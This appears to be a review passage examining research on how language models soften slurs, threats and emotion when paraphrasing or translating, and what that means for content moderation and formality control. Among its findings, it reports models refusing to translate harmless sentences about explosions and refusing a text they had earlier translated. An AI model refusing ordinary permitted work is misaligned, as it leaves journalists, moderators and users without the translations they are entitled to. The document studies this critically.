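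### Political discussion on Reddit after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Gavin Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied about 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,000 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They report that after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while the tone became calmer.

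They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by its use of phrases that one party's members favored in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. To remove seasonal effects, they compared the change after November 30, 2022 with the change after the same date a year earlier. The table shows both changes, calculated from their estimates. Positive numbers are moves in the conservative direction.

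| Authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal-leaning, infrequent | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Conservative-leaning, infrequent | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Almost nothing changed in the winter of ChatGPT's release. The effect that Gavin Wang and colleagues report comes from the year before, when both groups moved toward the center, and they acknowledge that their finding is relative to that year.

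The way the researchers sorted commenters could have produced that earlier movement. They classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to December 1, 2021, a period that includes the months just before the cutoff in the comparison year. Someone who happened to mention gas prices once that October would count as conservative, and their later comments would then drift back toward zero. The drift should be largest for people who comment rarely, because one phrase can decide their label, and the table shows this pattern. The researchers' tests with other dates address events such as the midterm elections, not this overlap. Sorting commenters by what they wrote before September 2021 would test this explanation.

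The effects are also tiny. A shift of 0.003 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation. The paper describes the shift as enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% of its side, but at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so even a very small shift moves a comment past many others.

The evidence for a calmer tone is stronger, because the change appears within the ChatGPT winter itself. Hostility scores fell by about 0.004, roughly 3% of a standard deviation, and toxicity scores by about 0.002, less than 1% of a standard deviation. But the comparison year had no midterm campaign, and discussion may have cooled after the vote on November 8, 2022. Anger, fear, sadness and surprise showed no notable change.

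The study also doesn't show that ChatGPT rewrote the comments. The researchers labelled as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that a detector rated least human, whereas the detector in *Machines in the Crowd?* flagged about 2.5% of Reddit posts. Hostility fell most among frequent commenters, who showed the fewest signs of using AI, and it also fell in comments labelled as human. Gavin Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed how everyone else wrote, but these results don't rule out another cause for the decline.

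## Slurs, insults and threats: paraphrase and translation before moderation

Asking a model to polish a message may invite it to remove an insult, but asking for a paraphrase does not. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, thousands of sentences containing slurs and slang and asked only for a paraphrase. The model hardly ever refused, but it usually made the offensive sentences milder.

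Linguists on the team collected 599 expressions from slang dictionaries and similar sources, including slurs against Black, gay and transgender people and abusive words for women. They took up to 45 sentences containing each expression from a large collection of web pages, for a total of 23,347 sentences. The model was asked to paraphrase each sentence three times. It refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, about 0.3%, a far smaller share than Llama-3.1-8B refused in Chen and Chen's toxicity test.

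One of the sentences opens with a homophobic slur as a greeting and then asks, in crude words, whether oral sex carries a risk of HIV. The three paraphrases changed the greeting to "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there", and only one kept the crude wording. The sentence reads like a letter to an advice column, so the greeting may have been a joke between reader and columnist. A moderator who saw only a paraphrase wouldn't know there had been a slur, and so couldn't judge whether it was a joke.

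### What the experts' ratings measure

Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated 1,250 of the originals and one paraphrase of each, without knowing which were which. Two people rated each sentence on a scale with four levels. The shift for a level c is

shift(c) = average of (level of the paraphrase − c), over all sentences originally rated c

so a sentence that goes from level 4 to level 2 contributes −2.

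| Level | Definition | Kept their level (%) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal or polite | Very respectful or refined | 87 | +0.16 |
| 2. Informal | Casual but not offensive | 52 | −0.38 |
| 3. Derogatory | Insults or demeans a person or group | 38 | −0.87 |
| 4. Taboo | Profane or obscene | 16 | −1.7 |

As with the climate tweets, some of this pattern could be regression to the mean, in this case because raters disagree. But disagreement alone would move about as many sentences up as down between any two levels. Ferrara and colleagues compared the two directions with Bowker's test and found an imbalance far too large to be chance.

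About 38% of the derogatory sentences remained derogatory, and 59% became informal or formal, levels that by definition contain nothing offensive. The average of −0.87 therefore gives the misleading impression that a typical insult becomes somewhat milder.

The figure for taboo sentences is a weaker measure of hostility, because the scale combines formality, insult and obscenity. A friend's cheerful swearing belongs at level 4, while a calm demand to drive a minority out of the country, which contains no obscenity, belongs no higher than level 3. Half of the taboo sentences became informal, but the ratings don't show which of them lost an attack on someone and which lost only a swear word.

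Ferrara and colleagues also had six small language models rate the sentences, and each agreed with the expert linguists on only 35% to 52% of them. The shift for taboo sentences was −2.33 by Llama 3.1 8B's ratings and −0.60 by Qwen 2.5 14B's. Several of the models tended to give a paraphrase the same level as its original. A company that used one of these models to check its own rewriting tool would therefore find much less softening than the linguists did.

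### Safety training as the cause

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to continue text from the web and other sources, then training it further to follow instructions, be polite and avoid harmful output. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that this further training causes the softening. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Their explanation is plausible, since a model trained not to write slurs may also leave them out of a paraphrase.

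Their experiment can't confirm the explanation because it tested only one model. The results also hint that safety training isn't the whole cause. The published shares and averages imply that over 40% of the informal sentences became formal, although they contained nothing offensive to remove. A general preference for tidy written prose, like the one that removed contractions from personal stories, would explain those changes.

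To test whether a chatbot's further training makes it soften insults, researchers could give the same sentences to the chatbot and to the base model it was built from. The results would be hard to interpret. A base model only continues text, so it needs a few sample paraphrases to show it the task, and it may copy their tone. Safety measures can also affect the base model. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026), developers filter toxic pages out of the text that models first learn from, and the filters can wrongly remove dialect and reclaimed slurs. If a base model softened insults too, this filtering could be the reason.

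Softening isn't an inevitable result of this kind of training, since Qwen3-8B kept far more of the hostility than Llama-3.1-8B did in Chen and Chen's test. But the two models differ in their data, their instructions and probably much else, so the gap can't be attributed to safety training.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, holds more constant by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that the researchers trained further on translation examples. They asked both models to translate toxic posts into English, and the copy refused less often in every language. People then checked a sample of the posts that a program had flagged as refused by the original model, and found that the copy had translated all of them.

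This is good evidence that refusals come from training, and that further training for a narrow task can remove them. It is weaker evidence about softening, because the researchers didn't measure whether the new translations were as hostile as the posts, and a model that stops refusing to translate insults could translate them politely instead.

### Translating first and classifying second

Meta's researchers were interested in refusals because moderation often begins with translation. Training a program to recognize abuse takes thousands of labelled examples, which platforms don't have for most languages. A platform can instead translate a post into English and run an English classifier on the result.

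*Translate, then Detect* tests this on posts and comments in 17 languages that people had labelled as toxic or not. It measures success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For 16 of the languages, the researchers compared the best result from translated text with the best result from a ready-made classifier that read the original but hadn't been trained on the same collection of posts. The table shows some of the results.

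| Language | Original text | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Translating posts before classifying them worked better than classifying the originals in 13 of the 16 languages. That count slightly overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best combination of translator and classifier for each language after seeing the results, and translation offers more combinations to pick from. With the same classifier throughout, translation still worked better in 12 languages. When a classifier was trained on similar posts in the original language, translation worked better in only three of seven languages.

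Four of translation's 13 wins are in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both methods did worse than guessing. Each language has thousands of comments, so a score of 0.38 is unlikely to be chance. All four datasets come from one collection of comments in Indian languages, as does the Hindi dataset, which also scored below 0.5. If the collection's labels were reversed, correcting them would change each score to 1 minus itself, and translation would lose in all four languages. Whatever the reason for the low scores, these wins don't show that translation helps in those languages.

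Translation helped more when it was of higher quality and when more text was available in the language. Platforms therefore gain least from it in languages with little available text, where they are also most likely to lack a classifier of their own.

AUC also doesn't capture one effect of softening. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change if translation lowered every score by the same amount. But a platform that removes posts automatically needs a fixed cutoff. If it removes everything that scores above 0.8, and translation lowers each score by 0.2, every post that would have scored between 0.8 and 1 stays up. The ranking simulation by Chen and Chen shows the related problem that arises when only some texts have been softened.

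A refusal creates a different error, because the English classifier scores the refusal message instead of the post. A platform could treat the refusal as a warning and send the original post to a person, but models also refuse harmless text. In *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 translated ordinary test sentences between English and four Slavic languages. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of them and PaLM-2 for 0.12%, while Google Translate skipped none.

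The sentences involved subjects such as drugs, explosives and killing. One system translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its filter blocked the Czech version, so the refusal depended on the target language as well as the content. Both models are several generations old, but the example shows why a refusal does not reliably indicate hostility, since a journalist reporting an explosion would trigger it too.

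### Keeping the insults in Chinese, Malay and Tamil

If softening is a default, the right instructions might override it. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make models translate abuse faithfully from Singlish, a colloquial English of Singapore that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and other languages. Moderators and safety-test developers need such translations because a classifier trained on sanitized examples won't detect real abuse.

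The researchers chose 20 Singlish sentences, half of them harmful, and had volunteers pick or write the best translation of each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The researchers then included some of these translations as examples in each request. To compare four models, they translated each result back into Singlish and measured its embedding similarity to the original. GPT-4o mini, which Ferrara and colleagues also tested, did best. People then rated 200 of GPT-4o mini's translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone.

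| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after translating back (%) | 77 | 80 | 81 |
| Human rating of the model's translations | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |
| Human rating of the volunteers' translations | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |

Tamil has the best similarity score but by far the worst human rating. Raters described many Tamil translations as "overly sanitized or emotionally flat", with softened insults and polite forms in place of casual ones, even when the meaning was right. The similarity score may not reflect this because embeddings respond weakly to emotion, as Moghadasi found, and because a model that translates polite Tamil back into Singlish may add the slang again.

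Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they tended to give low marks. They also rated the volunteers' translations and put the model 0.8 lower, so their low marks don't explain the whole result. In Malay the model and the volunteers scored the same. Ge and colleagues suggest that Singlish slang often has no direct Tamil equivalent, which would make it hard to keep the profanity without sounding unnatural.

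The experiment doesn't measure how much the examples helped, since the raters didn't score translations made without them. The volunteers, who came from public-sector organizations, softened some insults too. The researchers report that the volunteers applied stricter moral standards when writing their own translations. A model that copies such examples learns some of that restraint.

### Insults that translation adds

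Translation can also put an insult into a harmless sentence. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* by translating 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with NLLB-200, a translation system from Meta. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", were made by filling templates with nearly 600 terms for groups of people. The researchers counted a translation as toxic if it contained any word or phrase from a list of profanities, insults and sexual terms in that language.

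The share of toxic translations ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and was below 1% in all but 13 of them. Nonsense words led to insults most often (3.0%), followed by terms for sexual orientation (1.5%) and for gender and sex (0.7%). The system translated "gangly" in a sentence about a child with a Catalan word meaning "bastard". When it translated "I love being chubby" into French, it added a vulgar word with no counterpart in the English.

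The first example is a mistranslation and the second is an invention. To estimate how common each kind is, the researchers traced how much each output word depended on the source sentence. For nearly half of the toxic words, the source contributed more than 40%, which suggests mistranslation. The rest depended more on words the system had already written and are more likely to be inventions.

Later studies by Meta researchers used other systems, texts and detectors, so their figures don't form a trend. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) found added toxicity in 0.19% of cases when its system translated spoken versions of the same kind of sentence into text. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) found it in up to 1.7% of cases with one detector and 2.3% with another.

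The most recent and broadest test is in *Omnilingual MT*, in which Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present translation systems for more than 1,600 languages. They checked the toxicity of translations by two of these systems and two older models across 207 languages. The highest share of translations flagged was 1.10%, for NLLB-200 translating into English. They conclude that the systems "reliably preserve the toxicity profile of source texts".

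The test can't support that conclusion, because it measures only one direction. A classifier called OmniTOX gives every text a toxicity score z. The researchers subtract the average score for harmless text in that language, so that languages can be compared, and calculate

Δ = z(translation) − z(source)

The method flags a translation only if Δ is above a threshold and the classifier gives the translation a toxicity probability above 20%. A translation that removes an insult has a negative Δ, so it can never be flagged. A system that translated every post as the same harmless sentence would therefore almost never be flagged.

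The source sentences make this worse. Professionals wrote them to be free of toxicity, so there was no hostility for a system to lose. The researchers acknowledge that the collection may not provoke much added toxicity either, and a comparison with the earlier study suggests that they are right. Both studies tested NLLB-200 at about the same size, translating from English. In 2022, it added insults to as many as 5% of the sentences about groups of people in some languages. In 2026, it added them to only 0.07% of the harmless sentences, averaged across languages.

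The 2022 test has a similar gap. Its definition of added toxicity explicitly excludes toxicity that a translation deletes. Some of its English sentences are openly hostile, such as those that say "I hate" followed by the name of a group, but the word list found nothing toxic in any of them, so a system that changed "I hate" to "I like" would have passed.

To find out whether hostility survives translation, researchers would have to translate posts known to be hostile and ask bilingual readers to compare the versions. *Translate, then Detect* offers indirect evidence for some languages. After translation, a classifier separated toxic from harmless Turkish comments with an AUC of 0.96, which it couldn't have done if translation had removed most of the difference. But this result is only weak evidence of how strong the remaining hostility sounds, and it is no evidence about languages where translation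 is poor.

### A call to kill in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a crackdown on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and about 700,000 people fled the country. That month, someone wrote on Facebook in Burmese that all Rohingya should be killed on sight, using a slur for them, and that "none of them should be left alive". Facebook translated the post into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

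Stecklow (2018) reported this for Reuters in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, an investigation that found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Facebook didn't dispute the example and told Reuters its translation team was working on accuracy. A follow-up story carried by The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, repeats both versions of the post and quotes a Facebook spokeswoman, who said the company switched the feature off on August 28 because of the article and complaints from users.

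The error was a gross mistranslation by an older kind of system, and there is no sign that training in politeness contributed to it. It may not have stopped Facebook from removing the post, either. The translation feature was for users, and Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech. That system also had trouble with Burmese because of the way computers often display the script.

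A foreign journalist, researcher or aid worker who couldn't read Burmese and relied on the translation would have seen an odd remark about a rainbow and had no reason to report it. Softened translations can hide a threat in the same way, and they are harder to notice because they make sense.

Facebook's translator later made the opposite error in the same pair of languages. When China's president visited in January 2020, it rendered his name in English as an obscenity, while Google Translate got the name right. Facebook took more than a day to fix the error, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020). Facebook had therefore restored the feature it removed in 2018, and The Jakarta Post's *Facebook apologizes after vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name* (2020) describes that removal as temporary.

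*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) followed 232 hateful Facebook posts found between August 2025 and July 2026. More than half disappeared before the organization reported them, but over a third were still public a month or more after it first found them. The organization couldn't see how Facebook reached its decisions, so the figures don't show whether translation played any part. Most of the posts abused, dehumanized or spread false stories about a group instead of openly calling for violence. Such posts can be hateful without containing any listed insult, which makes them hard to classify for any system that translates them first.

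### Errors that harm targets and errors that harm speakers

Who a softened text harms depends on when a model softens it. If the model removes a slur before the writer posts a comment, the people it was aimed at never read it. If a model softens the comment later, while translating it for a moderator, the targets have already read the original, but the moderator who could remove it sees only the milder version.

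Softening a message before it is posted can harm speakers who aren't hostile. Someone who reports harassment needs to quote the harasser, and "he called me an unpleasant name" is a weaker complaint than one that repeats the actual word. Dan and colleagues also warn that systems for removing toxicity can suppress dialect and the ways minorities talk about themselves. These systems are therefore often most likely to alter the words of the people they should protect.

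Added toxicity mainly harms speakers, who appear to have written something they didn't. A platform may delete their post or suspend their account, and a mistranslated Facebook post has led police to arrest an innocent man. The 2022 results suggest that some speakers face more risk than others, since sentences about sexual orientation gained insults more often than most others. A gay grandparent who writes a friendly introduction could appear to be abusing gay people.

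When a model refuses to translate a post, the platform may treat the post as harmless and leave a threat up. If it treats the post as abusive instead, it may punish a reporter who described a bombing or a victim who quoted a threat.

A platform that knows its translator softens abuse might compensate by lowering the score at which it removes posts, but this shifts harm from the targets of abuse to people whose harmless posts are removed. Suppose translation lowers a real threat's score from 0.9 to 0.6, and a mistranslation raises a harmless greeting's score from 0.1 to 0.6. A cutoff of 0.8 leaves both posts up, and a cutoff of 0.5 removes both. No cutoff can separate them because their translations have the same score, so the platform needs the original posts to tell which is the threat.

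## Translating feeling and formality between languages

Translating English into French usually requires choosing between "tu", for a friend or a child, and "vous", for a stranger or a superior. An English paraphrase can avoid this choice because English uses "you" for both. Japanese and Korean make similar distinctions at more levels, mostly through verb endings. An English text often gives no sign of which form its writer would have chosen, so the translator has to guess. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, systems that translate into Japanese often produce text that is too casual or misuse the respectful forms.

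Take the tenant's demand to the letting agent, "Fix it this week":

| Translation | Form | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| French: *Réparez-le cette semaine.* | Command with "vous" | Firm but correct |
| French: *Répare-le cette semaine.* | Command with "tu" | Overfamiliar or contemptuous |
| Japanese: *Konshūchū ni naoshite itadakenai deshō ka.* | Deferential question | Like someone asking a favour |
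| Japanese: *Konshūchū ni naoshite kudasai.* | Polite request | Firm but courteous |
| Japanese: *Konshūchū ni naose.* | Bare command | Like a shouted order |

A bare command is blunt in English, but an annoyed tenant might easily write one. The bare Japanese command is much harsher, while the ordinary polite form includes the "please" that the tenant left out. A translator could try *naoshite hoshii* ("I want you to fix it"), but that turns an order into a wish. In French, the translator doesn't have to choose between "tu" and "vous" if the tenant is addressing the whole office, because the plural is always "vous".

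Translating into English can lose the difference between formal and informal "you". *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) includes an example from the translator Daniel Hahn, who had to translate "T'es fatigué, toi?" in a French novel. It means "Are you tired?", but the characters had spoken more formally until then, so the informal "you" shows that their relationship has changed. An English translator has to show this some other way, perhaps with a nickname.

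Some languages also require a choice of formality for people the writer only mentions. In Hindi and Bengali, a model translating from English must choose whether to use respectful pronouns and verbs for each person. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) tests whether models copy Wikipedia's inconsistent use of these forms.

Some swearwords and emotion words have no direct equivalent in another language. The Quebec French swearword "tabarnak" comes from the word for a church tabernacle, but "tabernacle" isn't a swearword in English, so a translator has to use a different swearword to keep the strength. The Portuguese "saudade" combines love, absence and longing. "I miss you" is plainer, but it can be the right translation of a sentence containing the word.

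### When different words have the same effect

A translation can therefore match the intensity of the original without matching its words. In Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel's *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4.5 translated five work emails (a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you) from English into Japanese. Employees of a large American technology company had written them as if to a supervisor. The study used three prompts. The first was only a request for a translation, the second added that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and the third also explained Japanese business etiquette.

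The five English emails contained 6 intensifiers, such as "terribly". The Japanese versions contained 7 with the plain prompt and 12 with each of the other prompts. The added intensifiers strengthened apologies and thanks, which is normal when a Japanese employee writes to a superior, so the higher counts are not evidence that the model sharpened the emails.

Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated how appropriate each translation's politeness, directness and formality were, from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 when the prompt said who was writing to whom, and 5.83 with the etiquette rules. Most of the improvement came from the information about the writer and reader, and the further gain from the etiquette rules was too small to distinguish from chance. The raters didn't see the English, so they could have given high ratings to a gracious translation of an email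 that was meant to sound annoyed.

In the request, the employee asks for two more days because a dashboard is out of date. With the etiquette rules, the model added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may read this as conventional modesty, but it also admits a fault that the employee never admitted, which could matter if anyone later asks why the report was late.

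The same difference in conventions can mislead English readers. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese coworker who answers "It is possible" when asked whether a report will be ready by five. The phrase can express doubt, but a literal translation sounds close to a yes.

A reasonable way to tell a model's error from a difference between languages is to check whether the target language had a wording closer in effect to the original. Comparing the model's translations with those of skilled human translators gives a rough answer. In the Singlish study by Ge and colleagues, the volunteers' Tamil translations scored higher than the model's, so the model could probably have avoided some of its errors.

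### Emotions after a round trip

In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) measured which emotions small language models preserve when translating. They used 7,386 English Reddit comments that people had labelled with one or more of 22 emotions. EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, translated every comment into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and back into English. Classifiers trained on other comments from the same collection then predicted the emotions.

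Wiśniewski and Czudy define the loss as

loss = score on the originals − average score on the five round trips

where the score is F1, from 0 to 100. The average loss was between 2.9 and 4.9 points, depending on the translator, the prompt and the classifier. The table shows some emotions for the best combination, which used EuroLLM.

| Emotion | Originals | After the round trip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
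| Anger | 56.8 | 47.2 | 9.6 |
| Joy | 58.1 | 51.3 | 6.8 |
| Surprise | 63.0 | 58.3 | 4.7 |
| Love | 81.0 | 76.7 | 4.3 |
| Sadness | 58.5 | 55.7 | 2.8 |
| Desire | 49.6 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| Gratitude | 92.0 | 90.5 | 1.5 |
| Fear | 59.6 | 59.4 | 0.2 |
| Optimism | 56.7 | 56.9 | −0.2 |

Wiśniewski and Czudy call desire, fear and anger the most fragile emotions, with losses of 21.8, 17.5 and 15.7 points, but those are the worst results for any combination. With the best combination, fear lost almost nothing and desire little, while anger still lost more than any other emotion. The evidence that translation weakens the emotional signal is therefore much stronger for anger than for fear.

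Polish had the largest average loss with this combination, 4.0 points. The paper reports by far the smallest loss for Spanish, 1.3 points, but its scores for the 22 Spanish emotions average to a loss of 2.3, about the same as German's 2.4.

One comment, translated into Polish and back, became "I'm so nervous!" under one prompt and "I am so angry!" under the other, probably because the common Polish word *zdenerwowany* can mean either "nervous" or "angry". Polish also has unambiguous words for anger, so this loss was avoidable.

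Round-trip translation makes testing easier because researchers need only English labels and an English classifier. But they can't tell from the result which of the two translations caused a loss, or how the Polish version would strike a Polish reader. They can also miss softening that the translation back into English reverses, as may have happened with the Tamil similarity scores.

One of the two prompts asked the models to focus on preserving "the emotions, tone, and intensity of the original text", without naming a particular emotion. With this prompt, EuroLLM's loss fell by at most 0.1 points, while Aya's rose by up to 0.2 and Gemma's by up to 0.8. The prompt still changed the wording of 28% of comments for EuroLLM in French, the lowest share, and 71% for Gemma in Polish, the highest.

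Wiśniewski and Czudy suggest that these models already try to preserve emotion, so asking them to adds little. Another explanation is that the classifiers missed what changed, because they identify which emotions a comment expresses but not how strongly. With the plain prompt, Gemma returned one comment as "Good luck! Hang in there!" With the prompt that asked for intensity, it returned "Go get 'em, tiger! You got this!" The second is much livelier, but both could easily get the same label.

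The prompt also affected refusals. With the plain prompt, Gemma replaced one abusive comment with a warning that it was better not to translate it. When asked to preserve the emotion, it translated the comment, including the swearing, but refused to translate a joke about necrophilia that it had translated with the plain prompt.

### Counting emotion words in Italian and English fiction

Literary translation is a demanding test because novelists choose how strongly to express a feeling. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) used the NRC lexicon to count emotion words in a million-token sample of Italian science fiction and in English translations of it by two small systems. The stories came from Wattpad, a site where amateurs publish fiction. One system, TowerPlus, is a language model specialized for translation. The other, NLLB, is a smaller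 version of the Meta system that added insults to harmless sentences.

TowerPlus and NLLB both used more emotion words in their translations than the Italian originals contained. TowerPlus generally amplified emotion more than NLLB, and it used significantly more words expressing trust, surprise and anticipation. The two systems mostly agreed on calm passages and disagreed most on emotional ones. Castaldo and colleagues describe the differences as modest but systematic.

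The increase over the Italian is weak evidence that the systems made the stories more emotional. Annotators built the NRC lexicon for English, and others later adapted it to Italian and over a hundred other languages, so it may cover emotional words better in English. If 20 of every hundred words in a story are emotional, and the lexicon includes 60% of them in Italian and 75% in English, the measured count would rise from 12 to 15, or 25%, even in a perfect translation.

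The grammar of the two languages also affects the result, because Castaldo and colleagues divide the number of emotion words by text length. The Italian *lo amo* has one emotion word out of two, while "I love him" has one out of three, so the English scores lower even though it is an exact translation. This kind of error can go in either direction and doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so a statistically significant result doesn't rule it out.

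Castaldo and colleagues also scored the texts with two trained models to check that the lexicon wasn't driving the result. The direction of TowerPlus's shift depended on the scoring method, which is a good reason not to call it sharpening. The comparison between TowerPlus and NLLB is more reliable because both sets of translations are in English and can be scored with the same lexicon. Counting the emotion words in human translations of the same stories would show how much of the increase comes from the lexicon.

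The other experiment avoids this problem by comparing only Italian texts. It uses 121 segments of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had translated from English. Professional literary translators then corrected each version (post-editing). The comparison text was a published human translation. The experiment also uses a different word list, built from the answers of native Italian speakers, which scores how closely each word is associated with eight emotions.

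Words on the paper's emotion list made up 33.3% of the human translation, compared with 33.0% for GPT-3.5, 32.7% for GPT-4 and 31.4% for Mistral. A list that covers a third of a novel's words must include a lot of ordinary vocabulary, so it probably can't measure feeling precisely. Post-editing made Mistral's text longer and raised its share to 32.4%, while slightly lowering the shares for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The post-editors added emotion words to all three translations, but they also added other words.

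Average intensity, measured by the strength of word associations, rose sharply when translators corrected GPT-4's text, rose slightly for GPT-3.5 and fell for Mistral. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that a fluent draft leaves translators free to work on style, while a poor one keeps them busy fixing mistakes. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one excerpt and three models.

They also counted how many of the 20 most intense sentences in the human translation had, in each version, an intensity within one standard deviation of the human translation's.

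| Model | Before post-editing | After post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Mistral | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The paper gives the GPT-3.5 result after post-editing as 62%, but 8 out of 20 is 40%. All six of its percentages fit a total of 13 sentences, not 20. Whichever total is right, each change is one, two or three sentences.

Regression to the mean would also make any other version look flat, because the researchers picked the passages where one translator had used the strongest words. Without a second human translation, the low numbers aren't enough to show that models in particular weaken an author's most emotional passages.

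### Getting the formality a user asks for

Formality is easier to measure than feeling, because in many languages it depends on a few pronouns and verb forms. Since about 2016, researchers have been building translation systems that accept a formality setting. In 2022, Nadejde and colleagues published CoCoA-MT, a test made of English conversations with formal and informal translations. Annotators marked the phrases that make each translation formal or informal, and a program looks for those phrases in a system's output.

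Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, used this test on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model. When the prompt named the register, the output matched it 95.0% of the time, averaged over eight languages, where 50% is chance. When the prompt only described a situation, such as a professional conference, the figure was 93.1%. The description therefore achieved

(93.1 − 50) / (95.0 − 50) = 96%

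of the control above chance. Users don't need to know a language's rules, then, as long as they can say who is talking to whom.

These figures exclude any translation that contained none of the marked phrases. For the situation prompts, the program could score 81% of the Dutch translations but only 39% of the Japanese ones. The 93.1% also comes from a second attempt. In the first, Merx and colleagues described one formal situation as an online forum where two strangers meet, and the model wrote formally in 90% of the Hindi translations and 72% of the Japanese ones, but in 7% of the German and 2% of the Spanish.

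They argue that the model was right and the test's answer key was wrong, because German and Spanish speakers often address strangers online informally. This seems convincing for those languages. The result still shows that the correct level of formality for translating an English sentence can depend on the target language, so a single answer key doesn't work.

Merx and colleagues also tested the model with prompts that didn't mention register. The table shows the share of scorable translations that were formal.

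| Conversation | French | Hindi | Japanese | German | Spanish | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 66 | 68 | 37 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Call centre | 95 | 95 | 70 | 78 | 56 | 29 | 29 |

The model adjusts its formality to the situation in every language, but its default level differs between languages. For a joke between friends, it would usually use "vous" in French and the informal "you" in Dutch.

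One French example shows how much an instruction can change a translation. The source is "I am glad that you agree", a sarcastic message between friends. Without an instruction, the model wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which is stiff and sincere. When told that it was a casual, sarcastic message between female friends, the model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, which uses the informal "tu" and keeps the sarcasm. But "finalement" suggests that the friend took her time to agree. The English doesn't say this, so only the situation could justify adding it.

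In a wider test, a model judge scored from 0 to 100 how well each translation fitted its purpose. Adding instructions raised the French score by 21 points for social media posts and lowered it by 1 for news, where a formal default already suits the text. The judge always saw the instruction, so the scoring favors translations that follow it. Human annotators also found that an accurate translation can have the wrong tone. One gave a Khmer translation 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, and wrote "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh."

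Instructions can make small models translate worse. With Gemma 3 4B, they raised the share of Javanese translations that failed completely from 7.0% to 45.5%. In most of these failures, the model answered in the wrong language or replied to the text instead of translating it.

Training a model to translate better can also make it worse at following requests for a formal or informal register. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), the older LLaMA-7b matched a requested informal register 98.2% of the time after seeing five examples. Accuracy fell as researchers trained models on more translated sentence pairs, and it fell more for informal requests, probably because much of the training text was formal. COMET, a standard score for translation quality, stayed almost constant, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the drop.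 *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) reports that general methods for keeping models from losing old skills don't preserve their ability to follow register requests.

Formality can also be hard to check. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, language models judging formality in Korean often confused two neighbouring polite styles, *haeyo* and the more deferential *hapsyo*. Adding simple rules about verb endings raised the models' agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94.

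### What translation products let a user set

DeepL, a widely used translation service, lets paying users set the formality of a translation to automatic, formal or informal. By default, it detects the formality of the source and matches it, which is difficult when the source is an English message with few clues. According to DeepL, the setting covers ten languages, not including Korean or Hindi, and the choice for Japanese is between polite and plain.

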